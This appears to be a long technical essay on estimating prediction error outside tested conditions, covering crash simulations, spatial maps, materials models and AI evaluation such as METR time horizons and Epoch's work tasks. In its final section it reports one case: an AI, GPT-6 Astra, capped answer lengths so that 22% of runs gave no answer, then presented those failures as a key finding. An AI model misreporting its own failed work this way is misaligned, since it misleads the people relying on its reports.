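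*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts* covers crash simulations for Europe's consumer safety ratings. Its pilot studies scored how closely simulated signals matched those from physical sled tests. The agreement was weakest for the lower legs, where the discrepancies seemed to come from scatter in the tests, the model of the crash dummy and the model of the car's legroom. The researchers could not separate these causes. A regression fitted to those discrepancies would include all three in its error estimate for a new crash, although scatter in the tests isn't a simulation error.

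Some engineers would rather prevent extrapolation than estimate its error. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, propose attaching a formal contract to each simulation model that specifies the operating conditions under which the model is valid enough and the accuracy it guarantees under those conditions. Software can use the contracts to assemble a suitable simulation for each test and to monitor whether the conditions hold while it runs. This avoids relying on an assumed trend, but it provides no error estimate for tests outside the specified conditions. Establishing the limits of those conditions also takes the same kind of measurements as an error regression.

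### How far the studies extrapolated

The table compares the four engineering studies by where they used the estimated error and how they checked it.

| System | Data behind the regression | Where the estimate applies | Check on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam under impact | 30 impacts in 4 configurations | Between the tested thicknesses and heights | None |
| Electric car on a dynamometer | 10 configurations, 3 measurements each | New configurations of the car | Additional physical tests |
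| Lane keeping, 2020 | 17 road scenarios, at least 2 runs each | Mostly between the tests, partly at lower speeds and in gentler curves | None |
| Lane keeping, 2021 | Two simulations with injected faults | Further simulated scenarios | Decisions compared with a simulated truth |

The foam study only interpolated. The 2020 lane-keeping study extrapolated somewhat but did not check the result, and the 2021 study checked its decisions without physical measurements. The electric car study included a physical check but did not clearly test extrapolation far beyond the measured range. None of the four therefore shows how well an error regression works for a step like the one from 12 to 20 MPa in the nozzle example.

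The Munich researchers could run a partial test with their existing road data. They could leave out the five slowest of the 17 scenarios, fit the regression to the other 12, and compare the estimated errors for the slow scenarios with the measured ones. The fit would still have nine degrees of freedom and a *t* of 2.26. Leaving out the sharpest curves instead would test extrapolation toward the conditions in which the car is most likely to cross the line.

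## Error estimates for predictive maps and materials models

The lane-keeping regression used two conditions, speed and lateral acceleration. Models learned from data often use many more. An ecologist mapping plant diversity across a continent may give a model 19 climate variables. A straight-line regression of the error on all 19 has 20 coefficients, so 50 field samples would leave 30 degrees of freedom. Adding curvature and pairwise interactions would raise the number of coefficients to 210, far too many to estimate from 50 samples.

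Researchers therefore often regress the error on a single quantity, the distance between a new case and the data the model learned from (the *training data*). They usually measure this distance in the model's input variables, or *predictors*, rather than in kilometers, so two mountain valleys on different continents can be close together.

A learned model's errors on its training data are misleadingly small because the model was fitted to that data. Researchers instead use the errors from cross-validation, which leaves out one group of data (a *fold*) at a time. This gives every training point an error and a distance from the rest of the data.

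Distance has no direction, so these methods usually estimate the typical size of the error, such as the root mean square error (RMSE), and not its sign. An analyst can use the estimate to widen an interval but not to correct a prediction.

### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a method for maps. It calculates a *dissimilarity index* for each location in four steps:

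1. Rescale every predictor by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, for example by how much the model's error grows when the analyst shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

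If *z*ⱼ is the rescaled value of predictor *j* at the new location, *t*ⱼ its value at a training point and *w*ⱼ its importance, the distance between them is

*d* = √[Σ *w*ⱼ²(*z*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²]

and the index is the smallest such distance divided by the average one. It is 0 if the new location has exactly the same predictor values as a training point. Above 1, the location is farther from its nearest training point than two training points typically are from each other.

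Suppose a model predicts the number of plant species from temperature and annual rainfall. Temperature has a standard deviation of 5°C and an importance of 2, and rainfall has a standard deviation of 200 mm and an importance of 1. A new location is 3°C warmer than its nearest training point and has 100 mm more rain. The weighted differences are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 1 × 100/200 = 0.5, so the distance is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3. If the average distance between training points is 2.6, the index is 1.3/2.6 = 0.50. For a location 5°C warmer than its nearest training point and with 300 mm more rain, the index is 0.96.

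Leverage measures distance from the middle of the tests, so it can be low in an empty gap between two clusters of data. The dissimilarity index is high there because it measures distance to the nearest data point.

### From dissimilarity to expected error

The *area of applicability* is the part of the map where the index is below a threshold. To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training point, using the nearest training point in a different fold. They discard values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile as outliers and take the largest remaining value.

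In the plant example, suppose the middle half of the training points have indices between 0.10 and 0.30. Any training index above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 is an outlier. If the largest remaining index is 0.58, the location with an index of 0.50 is inside the area of applicability and the one with an index of 0.96 is outside.

The analyst can then estimate how the error varies within the area. Meyer and Pebesma sort the cross-validated predictions by their index, calculate the RMSE in a sliding window of ten predictions, and fit a curve that can only rise. If the RMSE is 4 species around an index of 0.10 and 9 species around 0.50, the expected error at the first new location is 9 species. The curve stops at the threshold, so it gives no estimate for the second location.

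Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. They constructed 81 response variables across Europe from climate data, sampled each at 25 to 100 random locations, and trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The true error on average matched the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability but was much larger outside it. In one case, where the response ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

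The fitted curve was much less successful than the threshold. Within the area of applicability, it explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, since two locations with the same expected error can have different actual errors. The tests were favorable because the simulated responses depended closely on the predictors. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation when the predictors explain the response poorly.

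The threshold is partly a convention. In an earlier preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training points' indices, which gave 0.59 in the same case where the published rule gives 0.64. The choice of folds matters more. In another simulation, with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave an RMSE of 0.019, while leaving out whole clusters gave 0.036. Each estimate was roughly right within its own area of applicability, where the true error was 0.022 for random folds and 0.046 for whole clusters, but the area for random folds was much smaller. An analyst who applied the random-fold estimate to the larger area would understate the true error there by more than half.

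### Matching the validation to the map

This sensitivity has caused a long argument about how to validate maps. Random cross-validation often tests a model close to its training points, whereas spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of the map. The choice can greatly change how good a map appears. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil nematodes that seemed to explain 46% of the variation under random cross-validation but 19% under spatial cross-validation.

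Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing folds so that the distances from held-out points to the remaining training points resemble the distances from the map's locations to the training points. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that tries many groupings and keeps the one with the smallest area between the two cumulative distributions of distance. This calculation is the area validation metric applied to distances instead of outputs.

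To compare the three approaches, Linnenbrink and colleagues extended a simulation by critics of spatial cross-validation. A random forest predicted forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 predictors. The training points were spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or confined to a different region from the one being mapped. The researchers repeated each design 100 times and compared the estimated RMSE with the true RMSE.

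Random cross-validation worked when the samples were spread at random but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error for randomly spread samples. The adapted version gave reliable estimates in every design except the last, where the model had to predict a new region and even the adapted and spatial versions underestimated the error.

Splitting the training data cannot create distances larger than those already in the data. The eleven-test nozzle example had the same limit. Leaving out the pressures above 9.5 MPa tested an extrapolation of only 2.5 MPa, but the application needed 8 MPa. When Linnenbrink and colleagues restricted the predictions to the area of applicability, the estimates came closer to the true error, but only for the part of the map that remained. Two of the three authors had helped develop the adapted method, so an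 independent comparison would be useful.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) weights the validation errors to match the conditions of use. Suppose 80% of the validation predictions are close to training data, with a mean squared error of 4, and 20% are far away, with a mean squared error of 16. The overall RMSE is 2.5. If the proportions are reversed on the map, weighting raises the estimate to 3.7. Weighting can correct the mix of near and far cases, but only if the validation data include cases as distant as those on the map.

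Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that all of these methods are substitutes for measurements at randomly chosen locations across the whole map. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's average error without assumptions about distance. Collecting one is often impractical, especially when researchers must rely on old surveys from many sources.

### Distance and density in materials data

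Materials scientists have a similar problem when they train a model on known alloys and use it to screen new ones. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measure how densely the training data fill the space around a new material. They place a small hump over each training point, add the humps together, and calculate

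*D* = 1 − (density at the new point) / (highest density at any training point)

*D* is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where there are none nearby.

They tested this measure on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, using four types of model, for 20 combinations in all. The materials data covered diffusion in metals, the strength of steel, the effects of radiation on steel, and superconductors. To obtain unfamiliar test cases, they divided each dataset into clusters of similar materials and left out one cluster at a time. They then sorted the held-out predictions into ten groups by *D* and called a group unreliable if its RMSE was no lower than always guessing the average would give.

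Errors generally rose with *D*. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single threshold perfectly separated the reliable groups from the unreliable ones. But Schultz and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize its score on these same groups, and they acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting.

Individual predictions are harder to sort into good and bad than groups are. One of the better results came from a random forest for diffusion in metals. Without a distance threshold, 57% of its predictions had a smaller error than the typical error from guessing the average. Among predictions below the threshold, 96% did, and the threshold kept 89% of the good predictions. But in seven of the 20 combinations, the threshold with the best score accepted essentially every prediction. For the superconductor random forest, that score was 0.77, the same as accepting every prediction without calculating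 any distance.

Schultz and colleagues also checked the models' own uncertainty estimates. Like Haußmann and colleagues, they divided each error by the model's stated standard deviation, then measured the area between the distribution of the results and a standard normal distribution. This area also tended to grow with *D*. A threshold on *D* perfectly separated good uncertainty estimates from bad ones in nine of the 20 combinations, but did worse than a naive guess in two. A model's stated uncertainty is therefore often least reliable for unfamiliar materials.

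*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the same method to the work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface. It again found larger errors and less reliable error bars at greater distances. This supports the general pattern, but the relation between distance and error still has to be fitted separately for each model.

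### Distance compared with disagreement between models

There is no standard measure of distance. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemistry, offers 11 ways to check whether a molecule lies within a model's domain, including leverage, distance to the nearest neighbors and simple ranges. Researchers can also train several versions of a model on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ.

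Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared eight techniques, some in several versions. The work came from a problem at the drug company GSK, which uses sensor data to predict the yield of vaccine batches. They tested the techniques with seven types of regression model on five public datasets, which covered house prices in California and Boston, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone and wine.

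For each technique, Khurshid and colleagues ranked the test cases from most to least familiar and accepted them in that order until the average error reached a fixed limit. A better technique lets the user accept more cases. The table gives the share accepted for some techniques.

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Average share accepted | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 62% | 48 to 75% |
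| Leverage | 48% | 27 to 68% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 46% | 30 to 72% |
| Variance from a Gaussian process | 36% | 9 to 70% |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 25% | 9 to 34% |

A Bayesian neural network that produced both the predictions and their uncertainty estimates reached 68%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a more accurate model can accept more cases even if its measure of unfamiliarity is no better.

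Disagreement clearly performed best, but Khurshid and colleagues had split each dataset at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The test cases therefore came from the same population as the training data. The benchmark measured how well each technique ranked fairly familiar cases, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

In Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map of Europe, by contrast, the disagreement between the trees of a random forest did not follow the pattern of the true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them. Each tree's prediction stays constant as a predictor rises beyond its highest training value, so the disagreement stops growing however far the new case lies from the data. Disagreement helps find noisy or thinly sampled regions within the training range, but an analyst also needs a measure of distance to know when a case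 is outside that range.

### Equal distances, unequal errors

In Khurshid and colleagues' benchmark, the distance to the fifth-nearest point did much better than the distance to the nearest point. One likely reason is that a single nearby training point may be unusual or badly measured. The dissimilarity index doesn't distinguish a location with one close neighbor from a location with twenty.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, address this by counting the training points within the dissimilarity index's threshold distance. They simulated a map of Europe from 100 samples, placed either at random or in ten clusters, and compared the errors estimated from the index and from the count with the true errors. For the random samples, the index explained 57% of the variation in the true RMSE and the count 74%. For the clustered samples,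 the index explained 40% and the count 71%.

In a real map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training points, so the errors estimated from the count of similar points were larger there than those estimated from the index. Without a complete set of true values, it was impossible to tell which estimates were right. In the clustered simulation, the estimates based on the count were much too high in some places.

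A single distance leaves out direction, and counting neighbors does not restore it. In the nozzle example, 4 MPa and 15 MPa are both 3 MPa from the nearest test. Regression on distance would give them the same expected error, but the regression on pressure gives 3.27 K at 4 MPa and 2.61 K at 15 MPa. With only a few conditions, it is better to keep them as separate variables in the regression than to combine them into one distance.

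The size of the error also depends on how quickly the output changes. A location 3°C colder than any training point may have nearly the same vegetation, or it may be just cold enough for frost to kill the dominant trees. Meyer and Pebesma accept that a high index doesn't necessarily mean a large error, and they treat a high index as a warning that the error is unknown.

### When the relation changes

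A more serious problem arises when the relation between the predictors and the output changes. Suppose a disease kills half the trees in a region after the survey. The climate is the same, so the dissimilarity index stays low, but the model's biomass predictions are now about twice the true values. The same problem can occur between two regions with similar climates but different soils if the model has no soil data.

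Schultz and colleagues produced an extreme version of this problem by shuffling the outputs in their artificial dataset, which removed any relation between inputs and outputs. The distances did not change, but at every distance the model's errors were worse than those from guessing the average. Anyone who checked the errors would have noticed immediately, but in practice the relation may change only where there are no measurements to check against.

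Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that geographic distance can be informative even when the predictor values look familiar, because a faraway region may differ in ways the predictors do not record. But this gives only a reason for caution, not an estimate of the error. Meyer and Pebesma accordingly call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them.

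### Refusing to predict

Given these weaknesses, an analyst can use distance only to decide where to stop predicting. Meyer and Pebesma recommend leaving the map blank outside the area of applicability. The analyst can also set a stricter threshold by using the fitted curve to keep only locations where the expected error is acceptable.

Refusing to predict outside the area of applicability avoids the least defensible step in error regression, which is extending a trend to distances where there are no validation errors to support it. It can also remove a large part of the total error. In Schumacher and colleagues' simulation with random samples, the true RMSE was 0.10 over the whole map but 0.044 inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map. The remaining 10% must have had an RMSE of roughly 0.3.

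Filtering predictions by distance also discards good ones. Schultz and colleagues tested whether their distance measure could separate materials chemically similar to the diffusion data from dissimilar ones. For 95% of the accepted materials to be similar, they had to set a threshold that rejected 80% of the similar materials. A more lenient threshold kept 80% of the similar materials, but only 64% of the materials it accepted were similar.

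Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A chemist screening thousands of candidates can reject many good ones and still have others to choose from, although the most valuable discoveries may be among the least familiar materials. The engineers in the nozzle example have only one application point, 20 MPa. The average distance between their three test pressures is 3.33 MPa, and leaving out each test in turn gives indices of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Meyer and Pebesma's rule would set the threshold at 0.9 and accept pressures from 4 to 15 MPa. The index at 20 MPa is 2.4, so the engineers would get no estimate under this rule.

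That refusal is reasonable, but the engineers still don't know whether the air will condense. They would have to run a test at a higher pressure, redesign the tunnel to run within the accepted range, or go back to extrapolating from physics. For maps, Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the index to choose where to sample next. New measurements in the blank areas would enlarge the area of applicability and show whether the relation the model learned still holds there.

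## Predicting AI accuracy on untested datasets and tasks

For an AI system that classifies images or answers questions, the error is usually the rate of wrong answers, and the conditions are properties of a dataset or task. Researchers usually work with accuracy, the share of right answers, so an accuracy of 80% is an error rate of 20%. A hospital may want to know how often an image classifier will be wrong on the hospital's unlabeled scans, or a company may want to know how often a language model would complete a job unlike those in published tests. In both cases, an analyst can fit a curve to known results and use it to estimate the result for the new case, as the engineers did with supply pressure.

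### Accuracy and the distance between datasets

In an early version of this method, Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, regressed an image classifier's accuracy on the distance between a dataset and the training data. Each data point in this regression is a whole dataset. Deng and Zheng needed hundreds of labeled datasets and few existed, so they made their own:

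1. They started with labeled images from the same source as the training data.
2. They replaced the background of the images with a patch from a random photograph, then applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change in brightness. An altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the labels remained correct.
3. They repeated this with different settings to get 1,000 altered test sets of everyday photographs and 2,000 of handwritten digits.
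4. For each altered set, they calculated the classifier's accuracy and the set's distance from the training data.
5. They fitted a line to these pairs and used it to estimate the accuracy on new datasets from their distances alone.

The distance uses the classifier's *features*, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. If *μ*₀ and *C*₀ are the average and the covariance matrix of the features in the training data, and *μ* and *C* are those in the other dataset, the *Fréchet distance* is

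*D* = ‖*μ*₀ − *μ*‖² + Tr(*C*₀ + *C* − 2√(*C*₀*C*))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the average rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.9, the distance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Accuracy on the altered sets fell as distance increased, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng used the fitted line to predict accuracy on five real datasets. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the averages, and a summary of the covariances.

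| Dataset | Actual accuracy | Estimate from the line | Estimate from the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line is off by about 14 percentage points for both USPS and Caltech. Deng and Zheng explain that the Caltech images show objects against simple backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the training photographs. The distance is therefore large even though the accuracy is high. The neural network did better, probably because its input also included information about how the dataset differed.

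A prediction interval calculated from the altered sets would be hard to trust, even with 1,000 sets. The sets are not independent, because they all come from the same original images and the same short list of alterations, and their scatter around the line does not include the differences between altered and real photographs. The five real datasets are better evidence, but they are too few to establish how often the interval would contain the true value.

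A simpler method is to count the images for which the classifier's confidence in its answer exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the typical error was 1.5 points on the three photograph datasets, compared with 3.0 for the neural network and 8.6 for the line. On the digits, it was 18 points. An analyst without labels can't know which of these results to expect.

All of these methods estimate accuracy from the images alone, which can't fully determine it. Suppose two companies have the same photographs, but one counts pickup trucks as cars and the other doesn't. The classifier's accuracy will differ between them, yet every method above will give both the same estimate. Deng and Zheng acknowledge a more extreme case, in which the new dataset contains none of the classes the classifier learned. The regression would still give an accuracy estimate, but it would be wrong.

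### Rating what a task demands

A language model can be asked almost anything, so the distance between two sets of questions is even harder to interpret. An average score doesn't help much either. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems the model is likely to get wrong.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe each question by how demanding it is in different ways. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. For example, a classic test of whether someone understands another person's false belief may rate 4 for social understanding but 0 for quantitative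 reasoning.

The other two rubrics cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unusual the question is, which matters because an AI may have memorized a common one. *Volume* is how much work the question takes. If an AI gets 97% of simple additions right, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 74% chance of getting ten in a row right, even though each addition is no harder than before. A separate rating from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess, because multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

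Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and checked its ratings against human ratings. For each of 15 language models, they then plotted the success rate against the level of demand on each rubric and estimated the model's ability from each curve. They also trained an *assessor* for each model, a statistical model that predicts success or failure on a question from the question's ratings.

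The ability estimates make failures easy to explain. For example, an AI with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the AI's ability on that scale. The assessor predicts better, though, because it learns how the demands combine.

The assessor is fitted to far more data than the map models in the previous section. A linear logistic regression on all 19 ratings has 20 coefficients, the same number as the regression on 19 climate variables, but it is fitted to 16,108 questions instead of 50 field samples. The main difficulty is that the fitted relation may not hold for new kinds of question.

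Zhou and colleagues tested this by predicting results on tasks and benchmarks that they had left out of the training data. Leaving out a whole benchmark is the harder test because its questions often share a format and a source. The assessors outperformed both a method that used numerical summaries of the question's text and a language model fine-tuned to predict success, most clearly on the new tasks and benchmarks. This is probably because a level of reasoning means roughly the same thing across benchmarks, while topics and wording change.

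This is encouraging evidence for choosing conditions that have a meaning outside the original tests. But a better ranking of easy and hard questions is not enough to estimate an error rate. The assessor's probabilities also need to match the AI's actual success rate. If they average 80% on a new benchmark, the AI should get about 80% of the questions right.

New questions can also lie outside the range of the old ones. Six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, so a new benchmark may combine familiar demands in an unfamiliar way, like the untested mix of high pressure and low temperature in the nozzle example. The top label, 5+, covers everything from a hard examination question to an open research problem. Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, because higher levels can be added, but a fixed set of questions does saturate. When an AI answers nearly all of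 them correctly, there are too few failures to fit a model to.

To make testing cheaper, *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the dimensions to select a small subset of a benchmark's questions. Any systematic mistake in the automatic ratings would affect both this selection and predictions about new questions.

### Task length as the condition

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a single condition, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave AI agents a range of software tasks and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For the human time, they took the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. They then fitted a logistic regression for each AI:

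ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *β* is how steeply success falls with each doubling of that time, and *h* is the AI's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the right-hand side is −1.2. The probability of success is then 1/(1 + *e*^1.2), or 23%, and the expected error rate is 77%. The same formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 12 minutes.

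Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers an alternative to the logistic curve in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. For an AI with a horizon of 60 minutes, the success rate then halves with every additional 60 minutes. The table compares the two curves for this AI.

| Human time | Success, logistic curve | Success, half-life curve |
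|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The curves are fairly close for short tasks but differ enormously for long ones. An analyst who tested the AI only on tasks of up to an hour could easily fail to tell them apart.

The logistic curve also causes problems with real results. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that the fit is very sensitive to success on very easy tasks. A few failures on these tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent AIs, other reasonable curves would reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of curve therefore matters more for high-reliability figures like the 80% horizon, which people need when deciding whether to trust an AI with a job.

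### When an AI solves nearly every task

An attempt provides the most information about the horizon when its outcome is hard to predict. Logistic regression gives each attempt a weight of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's chance of success. This weight is 0.25 for a task the AI solves half the time but only 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time. One attempt at a task near the horizon therefore has about as much weight as 13 attempts at tasks the AI almost always solves.

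In the example above, with *β* known and one independent attempt per task, 40 tasks near the horizon would give a 95% interval from half the estimated horizon to twice the estimate. Ten such tasks would give an interval from about a quarter of the estimate to four times it. Adding hundreds of one-minute tasks would hardly narrow the interval.

This happened to METR's estimates as AIs improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But by February, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

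The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours is extrapolation. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate is.

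METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's published plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The logistic formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if experts overestimated all of these times by a factor of two, the estimated horizon of an AI in that range would be roughly twice as long as it should be. Running the AI more times on the same tasks wouldn't reveal the error.

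Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculate that if all attempts were independent, an AI would either succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%. Six attempts with a correlation of 0.5 would provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so an interval that treated all six as independent would be too narrow.

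### Testing the trend on new tasks

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They fitted METR's results for 26 AIs, replacing the straight line in log₂ *t* with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for an AI. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

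To check whether this curve predicts better, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from those of the other four. Both of their models outperformed the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the differences for most individual AIs were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

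This tests the prediction on new tasks but not on longer ones. The held-out families have similar lengths to the others, so the test gives little evidence about whether the trend continues beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should, and suggest that the curve could again become unusually flat or steep. As with the curved nozzle errors, adding more tasks of the lengths already tested would narrow the interval without correcting a wrong trend.

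A stricter test would be to fit the regression to tasks shorter than four hours and predict success on tasks longer than eight hours. It would work best for AIs of middling ability, because they fail often enough on both short and long tasks to be informative.

Human time is also a worse predictor outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ord points out that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AIs, and that AIs can quickly do some tasks that would take a person extremely long. METR's original study also used only tasks that could be scored automatically, which isn't possible in many jobs.

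Measuring human times for a new field is expensive, so *BRIDGE* (2026) instead uses AIs' performance on a task to predict how long it would take a person. This could extend the time scale to benchmarks without human data. But an analyst can't use these predicted times to check whether human time predicts AI success, because the predictions already depend on AI success.

### A condition nobody recorded

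Any of these regressions can fail if they omit a relevant property of the task. Results from the research group Epoch AI illustrate this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each AI. Epoch also tests AIs on its own staff's work and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees.

A high score on the index does not mean an AI can do the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AIs, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

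Differences on the index also don't necessarily carry over to work tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index in October 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on the tasks. Two AIs could also tie on the index but score 20 points apart on the tasks. A regression of task scores on the index would then give both the same estimate, whatever the shape of the curve, and would be off by 10 points or more for at least one of them.

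Chance also matters because the October test had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the difference between two AIs varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 9 points. Two equally good AIs could easily score 10 points apart, and chance could just as easily hide a real 10-point difference. Repeating each task several times and adding new tasks would make the comparison more reliable.

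A single index also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical version of the index. On the software version, it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled an employer who wanted software written.

An overall ranking on work tasks can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but they consider it bad at software engineering. Which AI makes fewer errors depends on the mix of work, so raising one AI's predicted score for every job could make some predictions worse.

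One likely missing condition is how clearly the task is defined. Hong and colleagues found that AIs did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the AIs it was testing. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how many such judgments they require.

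An analyst could rate how open-ended each task is and add the rating to the regression. This requires results from enough tasks at each level, and most benchmarks contain few open-ended tasks because such tasks are hard to grade automatically. The analyst also has to suspect that open-endedness affects the model's error before recording it.

It also matters which output the regression predicts. Epoch's 65% is the share of grading criteria that an AI's work met, not the share of tasks it completed acceptably. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected the AI's work on every one of these tasks or sent it back for revision. A regression that predicted the 65% perfectly would still give a misleading impression of how much work the AI could take over.

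A small direct test can be more informative than a regression on a large benchmark. If an AI does unacceptable work on all 11 independent, randomly chosen tasks, the employer can be 95% confident, without assuming any trend, that it would do fewer than 24% of similar tasks acceptably. Epoch's own tasks weren't a random sample, however. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, so the remaining tasks make the AIs look less capable of Epoch's work than they are.
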